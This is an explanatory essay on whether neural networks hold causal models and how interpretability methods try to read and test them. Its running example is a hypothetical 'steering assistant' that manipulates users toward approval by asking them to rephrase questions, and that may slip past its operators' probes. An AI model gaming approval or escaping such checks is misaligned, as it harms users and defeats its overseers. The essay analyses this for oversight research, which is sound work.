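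### Overwriting a single causal weight

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the SCMs inside the network. They recorded the activations just after the network had read an SCM's code, and trained linear probes to read each of the ten weights from them. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The probes' accuracy varied greatly between weights:

| Weight | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
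| w_11, the constant for V_1 | 1.00 |
| w_23, the effect of V_2 on V_3 | 0.77 |
| w_12, the effect of V_1 on V_2 | 0.76 |
| w_14, the effect of V_1 on V_4 | 0.65 |
| w_33, the constant for V_3 | 0.56 |
| w_44, the constant for V_4 | 0.50 |

The probes could barely read some weights even though the network's answers were almost perfect. This is odd because the network often needs w_44 to predict V_4, so the information must be available to it somewhere. It may be in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the network may compute w_44 only later, when it gets a query about V_4. Butkus (2025) mentions in a public thread about the work that the full paper also used more flexible probes. A researcher who relied on the linear probes alone would have concluded that the network represented these SCMs only roughly.

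To test whether the network uses the information the probes read, Butkus and Kriegeskorte took an SCM in which V_1 has no effect on V_2 (w_12 = 0). They gave the network a counterfactual query about this SCM and adjusted the activations in layer 3 in small steps until the probe read w_12 as 1. The network's answers then matched the correct ones for an SCM with w_12 = 1. In the example above, this would be like changing the answer from 1.1 to 2.3. Because they adjusted the activations only to change the probe's reading, not to produce a particular answer, the match is good evidence that the network was using this representation.

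But the abstract shows this for just one query. The probe for w_12 was right only 40% of the time in layer 3, hardly better than guessing. The probe may have been reliable for the SCM in question, but one successful edit doesn't show how often such edits work. Butkus refers readers to the full paper for more quantitative results.

### An agent that plans without a built-in model

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network answered questions about causes but didn't act on its answers. The steering assistant would have to predict the results of its own possible actions and choose between them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that comes closer. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle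 unsolvable.

The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its actions. It learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its network has three layers and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the puzzle, so the activations contained predictions that the probes weren't computing themselves.

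Together, the readings for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles the agent first represented an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves at the start, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately. The agent's ability to use this extra computation developed during training together with the internal routes.

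Bush and colleagues then tried to steer the agent. They designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, and edited the activations so that the squares on the short route read "never" and the start of the long route read as the way to go. In one set of puzzles the edit concerned the agent's own path, and in the other the path of a box. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size using randomly initialised probes:

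| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edit | Box's path | Box's path, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits clearly worked better than the random ones, although the random success rates varied so much between probes that their averages are imprecise. The lower rates for boxes matter because a box's movement is an effect of the agent's actions on the world, while the agent's predicted path is only a forecast of its own behaviour. Still, the agent's representation of where the boxes would go did influence its actions.

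This is strong evidence of an internal plan but weaker evidence of a general causal model, because a plan contains the predicted results of the actions the agent intends to take, not of those it has rejected. The agent must have some way of detecting blocked routes, but the evidence that it evaluates alternatives consists of selected examples. Also, everything that matters in Sokoban is visible on the board, and every push has only one possible result.

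The researchers also had to keep blocking the short route at every step. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether a single edit could be enough. Their network predicts the motion of two discs that can collide, and keeps a running internal state of 192 numbers. They changed this state once, along four directions, to give one disc a different velocity. The network then ran for 12 steps without further input, and its predictions followed the path the disc would have taken with the new velocity closely enough to pass tests Liu and Chen had set in advance.

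The edit's effect spread through the network's own predictions, as a causal model would require. However, the training data had included many "what if" trajectories with altered velocities. When Liu and Chen tried to change a disc's position instead, the edit failed their checks for specificity. It may therefore be possible to edit one cause in a network cleanly but not another.

### Learning to experiment by watching experiments

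A causal model doesn't have to be complete when training ends. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can learn how to discover causes and then do so in situations it has never seen.

Their environment has five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every episode. The agent has five steps to set variables and watch what happens, and then has to make one particular variable as large as possible. In training, the agent learned only by imitating records of an expert that tested every variable and then used the results.

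In all the training episodes, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent in environments where D was the strongest influence on E. The agent identified this new connection through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than those of four simpler strategies, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, it also experimented correctly on combinations of variables that it had never seen tested.

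Lampinen and colleagues judged the agent by its behaviour and did not decode the graph from its activations. But a stored list of responses, like the one the clerk used in place of the doctor, would help little here, because the strengths of the effects change in every episode. The agent must have kept some record of its experimental results in its activations, since its weights stayed fixed.

A network could therefore pass an inspection at the end of training and still build a causal model later, while in use. The steering assistant might start out without a model of what influences approval. If it had learned a general method for testing such influences and could retain the results, it could build one by trying different requests on users. It would need to be able to act, however. Lampinen and colleagues found that observation alone was not enough for their agent when they tested it.

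### Beliefs about a hidden cause

Other networks learn only from observations. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) examined what such a network represents when two effects have a common cause, in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They distinguish causal relations among a network's own parts from those in the world that produced the data. Some earlier experiments could not separate the two, because each symbol depended on the symbol a fixed number of places before it. A network whose attention followed these positions would automatically match the true causal process.

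To avoid this, Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers, with 4,051 weights each, on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stands for a cause and two for its effects, and each can be positive or negative. In one setting, each effect has the same sign as the cause 80% of the time. Seeing one positive effect therefore implies an 80% probability that the cause is positive. Seeing two raises the odds to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the effects have opposite signs, the probability is 50%.

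The networks learned three settings, each with its own symbols and connection strength. In one setting, the training never included the cause after both effects, so the networks had to work out from the other two settings how to combine the evidence. They did this fairly well, but their answers were not confident enough when both effects agreed.

The researchers found a direction in the networks' activations that encodes whether the evidence is positive, negative or neither. A later step amplifies this signal by an amount that depends on how many effects the network has been given. When the researchers added a fixed amount along this direction, the predictions for the cause and for the other effect changed together, as probability theory requires. For example, if a network assigns an 80% probability to the cause being positive, it should assign a 68% probability to the other effect being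 positive.

These networks hold something like a belief about a cause they haven't yet seen, and use it consistently. But this isn't enough for a causal model, because the same statistics would arise if the first effect caused the supposed cause, which then caused the second effect. Only an intervention would distinguish the two structures. Setting the first effect from outside would change the second if they were linked in a chain, but not if they merely shared a cause. The training data included no interventions, so, as Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge, the hidden variable's exact causal role can't be recovered in their setup.

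### An apparent discovery that disappeared

In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next values of several time series, such as climate measurements. Multiplying the weights at the network's input by those at its output gives a table of how strongly each series influences the prediction of every other. This table at first seemed to match the true causal graph, and to match it more closely when the data included interventions.

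They then tested their own claim, first by replacing the network, a sequence model called Mamba, with a much simpler linear one. The linear model recovered the graphs at least as well on all the artificial data sets. On one of them it scored 0.94 and Mamba scored 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mamba's apparent discovery of causes was therefore ordinary linear regression, which does not need such a complicated network.

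Standard statistical methods did better still. On a weather-like simulation with known equations, the Mamba network scored 0.722, and a dedicated method for finding causes scored 0.986. On real climate data, the network ranked first, but only after the researchers removed two supposed causal links between measurements that were really the same signal with opposite signs. With those links included, the top-ranked method was the one that ranked last after their removal.

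About 60% of the advantage from interventions came from the larger size of the data set that included them. In addition, the "interventions" gave a variable a new random value at every step instead of holding it at one value. With proper do(X = c) interventions, the advantage was significant in only 3 of the 12 settings and was close to zero on average. The original result had looked especially convincing because it was statistically significant in all 12 settings, with a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 of arising by chance. Lade and colleagues note that repeating the original experiment 20 times instead of 5 had only made the misleading result look more certain.

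This evidence covers only one way of reading a graph from forecasting networks' weights, so it doesn't prove that the networks lack causal models. It does show how easily a correct-looking graph can come from something simpler. This problem is a greater concern for the graphs that Rohekar and colleagues derived from attention than for the studies of Sokoban and of common causes, in which researchers also changed the activations and checked the consequences.

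Math and Lienhart (2026), in *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, reach a more optimistic conclusion with a different method. They use a trained network's predicted probabilities to test which events in a sequence are statistically independent, and build a causal graph from the results. Their method beat the strongest alternative by more than 20 points on a standard accuracy scale, both on artificial data and on vehicle logs containing 29,100 types of event. They also prove that an upper limit on the errors in the graph falls as the network's predictions improve.

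Their result is compatible with that of Lade and colleagues. A good predictor contains a lot of statistical information, which an analyst can turn into a causal graph with suitable assumptions, for example that causes come before effects. The analyst's method then supplies the step from association to cause, which the network itself may never take.

### How much of this applies to large language models

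Large language models often give correct answers to questions about causes, but this could be because the answers were in their training data. Matej Zečević and colleagues (2023) called them "causal parrots". In Butkus's summary of this view, text contains causal information, but the models memorise and recite it without having causal models of their own. Moritz Willig and colleagues, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, similarly wrote that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and should not be expected to generalise.

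The experiments with small networks count against the general form of this argument. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network answered counterfactual questions whose answers were not in its training data, and Lampinen and colleagues' agent used a causal link that had never occurred in training. Recitation can't explain either result. But neither network learned from ordinary text, where recitation is often enough. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. It could apply strategies for experimenting to new cases if its prompt contained a few examples with explanations. This is evidence that a real language model can generalise, but it doesn't show what went on inside the model.

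More recent tests also examine models' answers. *ReplaySCM* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models have to infer causal mechanisms from the results of interventions. On one group of 71 items, Gemini 3.1 had a combined success rate of 93%, Grok 4 of 91.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 of 70.4%. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about 3 billion weights, on interventions and counterfactuals in loosely worded arithmetic problems. It solved 13.8% of them, and still only 19.4% after the researchers had trained it on formal causal problems written as code. The improvement suggests that some of the skill carried over from code to ordinary language.

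A network can also predict successfully with a world model that is partly wrong. Mohammadpour and Franke use a strict standard for what a perfect predictor must distinguish. Two histories belong to the same state only if every possible continuation has the same probability after both. They compare this standard to methods from Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), who studied networks trained on taxi routes. Such a network could fall short of the standard and still predict a permitted turn almost every time. For instance, it might confuse two intersections that allow the same turns, or represent one intersection as two different places depending on the taxi's route there. These errors would do little harm on familiar routes, but could send the taxi the wrong way after a detour.

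The forum post *Whack a mole with a broken hammer* describes an error of this kind in an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model read lists of login events, such as failed attempts, that never mentioned the system's current state. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the correct state 88.6% of the time. When only the order of the events determined the state, the probe was right 80.8% of the time, compared with at most 60.4% for any method that ignored order. So the model was keeping track of what had happened. But the probe could not distinguish an account with two failed attempts from one locked after three, in any layer, even when the prompt explained the rule. A correct password would have a different effect in each of these states, and a causal model has to include that difference.

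This was an informal study of a small model, and larger models may well count to three. But it suggests that a language model's internal model can be detailed in some places and miss an important distinction in others. Training put strong pressure on Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network to get every weight right, since each one affected its training error. A language model can often predict text well with a rough model of how something works, or with a memorized description of it.

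Butkus lists the extension to real language models as an open question, and Mohammadpour and Franke warn that their results don't transfer directly to large models. Scale could help, since a larger network has more room for accurate models of more things. But the experiments are harder to repeat at that scale, because the researchers trained their probes and checked their edits using every variable in the small worlds and its true value, and ordinary text doesn't come with that information.

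## Why can designers not simply read the causal model out of a network?

Designers can record all of a network's weights and activations, but for a system like a chat assistant they have no list of variables to look for. Researchers have to guess what the network might represent and then test the guess, and each test answers a narrower question than "what causal model does this network contain?"

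### Checking a probe against meaningless labels

A probe may predict a property with 90% accuracy because of what it learned in its own training, not because the network represents that property. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels.

Designers could check a probe that reads the difficulty of questions from an assistant's activations by training a second probe on random labels. They could toss a coin for each topic, so that all cooking questions might be labelled "red" and all tax questions "blue". Because the colours are random, the second probe can predict them only by memorising which topic got which colour. If the difficulty probe scores 90% and the colour probe 88%, the probe can learn almost any labelling, and the 90% is weak evidence that difficulty is easy to read from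 the activations. If the colour probe scores only 55%, difficulty probably is easy to read from them.

A good result on this check still says nothing about whether the assistant uses the information. For that, researchers have to intervene.

### Patching activations from one run into another

Activation patching finds where in a network the difference between two inputs affects the output. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Researchers run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt, but replace its activations at one layer and one word with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "Paris", information that distinguishes the two prompts passes through that place. Repeating this for every layer and word maps where that information travels through the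 network.

The map doesn't show which information a later step uses, because the pasted activations may encode the city, the country and the name of the monument at once.

Negative results are also hard to interpret, because a network may carry the same information along several routes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Someone who patched those neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

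### Swapping a partial sum

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a framework for testing a complete hypothesis about how a network gets from its input to its output. Researchers write the hypothesis as a causal graph and match each variable in the graph to some part of the network. They then run the network on two inputs, replace one part's activations in the first run with those from the second, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

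Take a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, which means that it works out S = a + b and then adds c. The researchers believe that a certain group of neurons holds S. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3, for which it answers 6, and on 7, 5 and 4, for which it answers 16. Then they rerun the first sum with that group's activations taken from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the network now has S = 12 and c = 3, so it should answer 15, which is the correct answer to neither sum. Other hypotheses about the group predict other answers:

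| What the group of neurons holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| a and b, not yet added | 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 |
| b + c | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| a only | 7 + 2 + 3 = 12 |
| The finished total | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of sums and report how often the output matches the prediction. A high score on varied pairs is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the graph has to predict specific wrong answers that the network would not normally give.

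But two of the hypotheses in the table predict 15, and they will agree on every other pair of sums too. If the group holds a and b separately, the network hasn't computed S there. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by looking for a smaller part of the group where a swap changes only a and produces 12, but they would only do this if they had thought that the group might hold a and b separately.

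The graph in this example describes the network's own steps. Such a graph is evidence that the network has a model of the world when its variables stand for things in the world, such as how hard a user's question is or whether she will approve of the answer.

### Reading the words a model is about to use

Probes, patching and causal abstraction all start from something a researcher has specified, whereas the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, starts from the model's vocabulary. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which are measures of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), the lens finds patterns of activity that raise the probability of particular words later in the model's text. A researcher can therefore see which words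 the activity in an intermediate layer makes more likely, without having guessed them beforehand.

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the patterns, and in one demonstration swapped "spider" for "ant". The logic is the same as in the sum. If a model answers a question about legs by computing the number from an animal it represents internally, swapping the two patterns should change its answer from eight to six.

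The lens reaches only the part of a model's activity that Gurnee and colleagues call J-space, which consists of the representations in a position to influence the model's output. It also produces words without showing the causal links between them. Seeing "spider" and then "eight" suggests that the model derived the second from the first, but testing this requires the swap.

### Several concepts in the same numbers

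The variables are harder to find because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. A forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, points out that the two are different, since polysemanticity is an observation about neurons and can have other causes.

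A small example illustrates the problem. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the network has to represent three concepts. It can point them in three directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, a later step multiplies the activations by that concept's direction and adds up the results. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for that concept and −0.5 for each of the other two. This does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together and later steps ignore negative readings. However, a researcher who raises the first concept by 1 to test its effect also lowers the other two readings by 0.5 each, so any of the three could be responsible for a change in the output.

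With more dimensions, the overlaps are smaller but more numerous. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, studied these overlaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features", or directions, from a long list. Theirs had 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model whose layers pass on 2,304 numbers. By a standard bound, that many directions in that many dimensions must have a typical overlap of at least 0.02, where 1 means identical directions.

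Miller and colleagues proved a limit on how far the actual effect of changing a feature can differ from the intended one. Under simplifying assumptions, the average squared difference is at most

½ ‖A‖² (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

Here d is the number of features, μ is their average squared overlap, K is the number active at once, σ² is the variance of their strengths, δ is the size of the change, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which features can affect the output. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, small overlaps guarantee clean interventions, but large ones don't rule them out.

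They then trained the autoencoder to reduce the overlaps and adjusted Gemma to work with it. In one test, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a problem about how many pages a man writes in letters each year. The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer of 624. Scores on a standard set of maths problems didn't fall. But this procedure modifies the network to make it easier to intervene on, so it can't show what an unmodified network was doing.

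Ordinary language models also show evidence of overlap. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of four families of models, with up to 70 billion weights. They found that the directions for different words overlapped, and that the overlaps shrank in proportion as the models got wider, as their theory of superposition predicted.

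### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe may also read information that the network never uses. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured how common this is during training, using copies of six Pythia language models saved at eight stages each. At each stage, Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the correct answer to a task from the activations, how well the model's own output separated right from wrong answers, and whether adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the output. Xun also added random directions of the same length at the same place as a baseline for the last test.

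The probe already scored at least 0.99 in every model at the earliest stage, after 1,000 training steps, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' outputs lagged far behind. Those of the largest model started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the last stage, after 143,000 steps. In the interventions, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, and it made the answers worse in four of the other five.

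Most of these representations had not become causal by the end of training, despite the paper's subtitle, *Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal*. The only positive effect appeared in the largest model after 8,000 steps and had disappeared by the next stage. With 48 tests, an effect of that size would appear by chance in about one such study in four. Xun had also registered two predictions about when the change would happen, and the results were inconclusive for both.

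Xun kept the interventions simple, pushing the activations in one direction at one place, so the models may have used the same information in another form or somewhere else. Stronger pushes made no difference, which is evidence against the edits having been too weak. A probe score of 0.99 so early in training also suggests that the answer may have been easy to read from the prompt, in which case even a barely trained network would pass it on.

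Still, the study gives reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence of a causal model. Taking a failed probe as evidence that a network has no causal model can also be a mistake, since Butkus and Kriegeskorte's linear probes could barely read some causal weights that their network evidently used.

### Different explanations that pass the same test

In the swap test on the sum, two accounts of the same neurons made identical predictions. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is common even in tiny networks. They trained the networks on logical functions and could check every candidate explanation because the networks were so small.

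Different causal graphs can produce the same output. For example, a network that reports whether exactly one of two switches is on could compute "at least one is on" and "both are on", and answer yes if the first is true and the second is false. It could instead compute "only the left is on" and "only the right is on", and answer yes if either is true.

Méloux and colleagues found several parts of a network that could each reproduce its behaviour alone, and several valid interpretations of a single part. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the same network, and one algorithm matched it in several places. They note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control the network. But an operator worried about exploitation wants to know how the network will behave in new situations, and two explanations that fit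 every test so far may predict different behaviour there.

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the alignment map can be as complicated as one likes. Causal abstraction needs this map to translate a network's activations into the variables of the hypothesised graph. Researchers normally use simple maps, such as picking out certain neurons or taking weighted sums of them, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

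The reason is roughly that each input leaves a distinct pattern in the activations. A complicated enough map can recognise the input from that pattern, carry out the proposed algorithm itself, and write back whatever activations produce the required output. One experiment used test sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With complicated maps, language models with random weights passed the swap test 100% of the time, although an untrained model can't do the task.

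Keeping the map simple prevents this, but it assumes that networks store their variables in a simple form, which they don't always do. Pierucci and colleagues mention earlier work that found a model arranging weekdays and months in circles, which it used for arithmetic on dates. Researchers may miss a real variable if they allow only simple maps, but allowing complicated maps may lead them to find a variable that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complicated a map to allow.

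Similar disagreements occur with large models. *The Story So Far*, a history of the field for general readers, reports that teams who mapped the same AI system got different results.

### Variables that have no name

A probe needs labels, and people can label only what they have a concept for. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether language models also use "xeno-representations", their term for distinctions that match no human concept.

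Pierucci and colleagues argue that such distinctions are possible because a network's internal state has more properties than there are descriptions. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle put all descriptions in a numbered list. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, their properties are too numerous for any such list. The argument is valid, but it would apply just as well to a thermometer, whose reading also varies continuously. As they say, whether trained models use any of the properties that have no description is an empirical question.

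Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that the same odd combinations of concepts share features in language models with different designs and training. These associations affect the models' behaviour even though people can't fully make sense of them. The associations may still have an explanation in ordinary words that nobody has found yet.

Researchers could still experiment on a variable that has no name by finding the pattern that represents it, recording when it occurs, changing it and measuring the effect. Pierucci and colleagues therefore distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. An operator might learn that pattern 4,417 makes the assistant ask people to rephrase their questions, without knowing what the pattern stands for. The operator could then suppress the behaviour but could not judge whether it was legitimate.

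### Relations that nobody thought to test

Causal abstraction can confirm or refute a graph that someone has proposed, but it doesn't generate the graph. Trying every graph isn't practical, because even ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs, and that assumes the researchers already have the right ten.

The steering assistant shows why this matters for exploitation. Its operators might suspect that it pads its answers or flatters users, so they train probes for length and flattery and test whether these affect its choices. Both tests could come back clean because the assistant relies on a different causal relation, in which asking for a rephrased question leads to an easier question, and the easier question leads to approval. The operators could test for this relation if they already suspected it. They would need to align a variable such as "expected difficulty after rephrasing"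 with some part of the network, then swap that part's activations between two conversations and see whether the request to rephrase disappears.

Some methods begin without a hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders produce features that nobody specified, the Jacobian lens lists words, and natural language autoencoders turn activations into written descriptions. These tools widen what researchers might notice, but they still have to spot the important item among thousands, guess how it connects to the others and test that guess by intervention.

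### The case that networks are readable after all

Some researchers think the obstacles come mostly from poor tools or badly designed networks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports progress with "circuit sparsity", in which researchers isolate the small set of connections responsible for a task. Many of the resulting circuits were simple enough to understand fully in a day. It also acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in the same models are much harder to interpret. It lists a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, as a future goal.

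In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Nick Cammarata argues that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, helped to establish the idea that networks are tangled, but he now thinks the field misread its main evidence.

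The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects a V shape they share. He attributes most of the remaining confusion in that network to its architecture. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with more modern components, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Earlier work had found almost none.

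He explains many odd mixtures in language models by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one thing and then branches out to related things. For instance, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron combined them arbitrarily.

Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of neurons, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan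 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. In GPT-2 XL, the model that OpenAI had studied, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The criteria may still differ, and he acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations one includes.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron in another Qwen model. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, because a description like "Colorado" separates passages about Colorado from random ones even if it would fail on passages about Utah. A harder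 test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the strong, describable activations account for most of the model's predictive performance on average, but a relation that matters only in rare situations could still depend on the weak ones. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

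Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by using the Jacobian lens to examine what each neuron contributes to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" to the output for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. These inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

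These findings make polysemantic neurons less of an obstacle, but they do not contradict the evidence of superposition in output layers. This is because Liu, Liu and Gore measured the directions that represent words, and many neurons that each have a single function can still write to overlapping directions.

Critics doubt how much follows from the essay. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. Cammarata has since qualified his best-known example. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common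 feature. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes two other sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% needn't conflict, because labelling a neuron achieves much less than explaining a computation. Even the labels leave gaps when many neurons work together. If researchers understand 97% of poles, and a computation uses 50 of them chosen at random, they have about a 22% chance of understanding all 50. Nanda made the related point in the Hindustan Times article that a neuron for pointed objects seems harmless, but combined with one for socks it could form part of a plan to take over the world.

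To deal with the problem of unsuspected relations, Cammarata proposes mapping the whole network from its parts instead of searching it for a concept like deception, whose components nobody can list in advance. Explaining one neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, so he expects the work to get easier as more of the network is mapped. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls that idea highly speculative.

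Identifying a network's causal model depends on knowing how its neurons are connected. The steering assistant might have one neuron that clearly represents "hard question" and another that clearly represents "ask the user to rephrase". A helpful assistant would also have both, probably with a link between them. To tell the two assistants apart, the operators would need to know whether that link passes through a prediction of what the user meant or a prediction of whether she will approve.

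## Can behaviour alone tell operators what a system will do next?

Operators who can't read a system's causal model can still watch what it does. Richens and Everitt proved that a robust agent's decisions reveal its causal model, but only to someone who sees those decisions under every relevant shift. Operators normally have records from a few settings and want to predict behaviour in a new one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how far such records can narrow the predictions, and found that even a complete record of a competent system in one setting may not rule out any of its options in a new one.

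### A competent system with an unknown model

Bellot and colleagues assume that the system behaves as if it consulted a structural causal model (SCM) and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under it. They call any probability that follows from the SCM a belief, for example an 80% chance that a treatment will work. The SCM is only a description that fits the system's behaviour, so the results don't depend on how the network computes its decisions.

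They also assume that the system is competent in the setting where operators have watched it. A system is "grounded" in a setting if its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision it could take there. This is plausible for a system that learned by trying decisions and seeing the results. The operators know these effects too, because they have recorded what followed each decision. But grounding doesn't cover what would happen if someone changed the setting.

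A system is "weakly predictable" in a new setting if operators can rule out at least one decision because some other decision is better according to every model that fits the records. It is "strongly predictable" if they can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if operators can rule out the dangerous decisions.

### Two models that fit one medical record

In the main example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Success also depends on the patient's blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1, and on hidden factors such as fitness. There are five equally common types of patient:

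| Type | Blood pressure Z | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works |
| 3 | 0 | works | fails |
| 4 | 1 | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

The operators can't see the types, only how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Among patients with Z = 1, the rates are 50% and 100%.

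The operators now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at Z = 1. The record seems to favour treatment 1. However, patients of types 2, 3 and 5 never had Z = 1 in the record, so a grounded system could expect anything of them. Bellot and colleagues give two models that the system might have, here called A and B. With Z fixed at 1, they predict:

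| Type | A: treatment 0 | A: treatment 1 | B: treatment 0 | B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | works | fails | works |
| 2 | fails | fails | works | fails |
| 3 | fails | works | works | fails |
| 4 | works | works | works | works |
| 5 | fails | works | works | fails |
| Expected success rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

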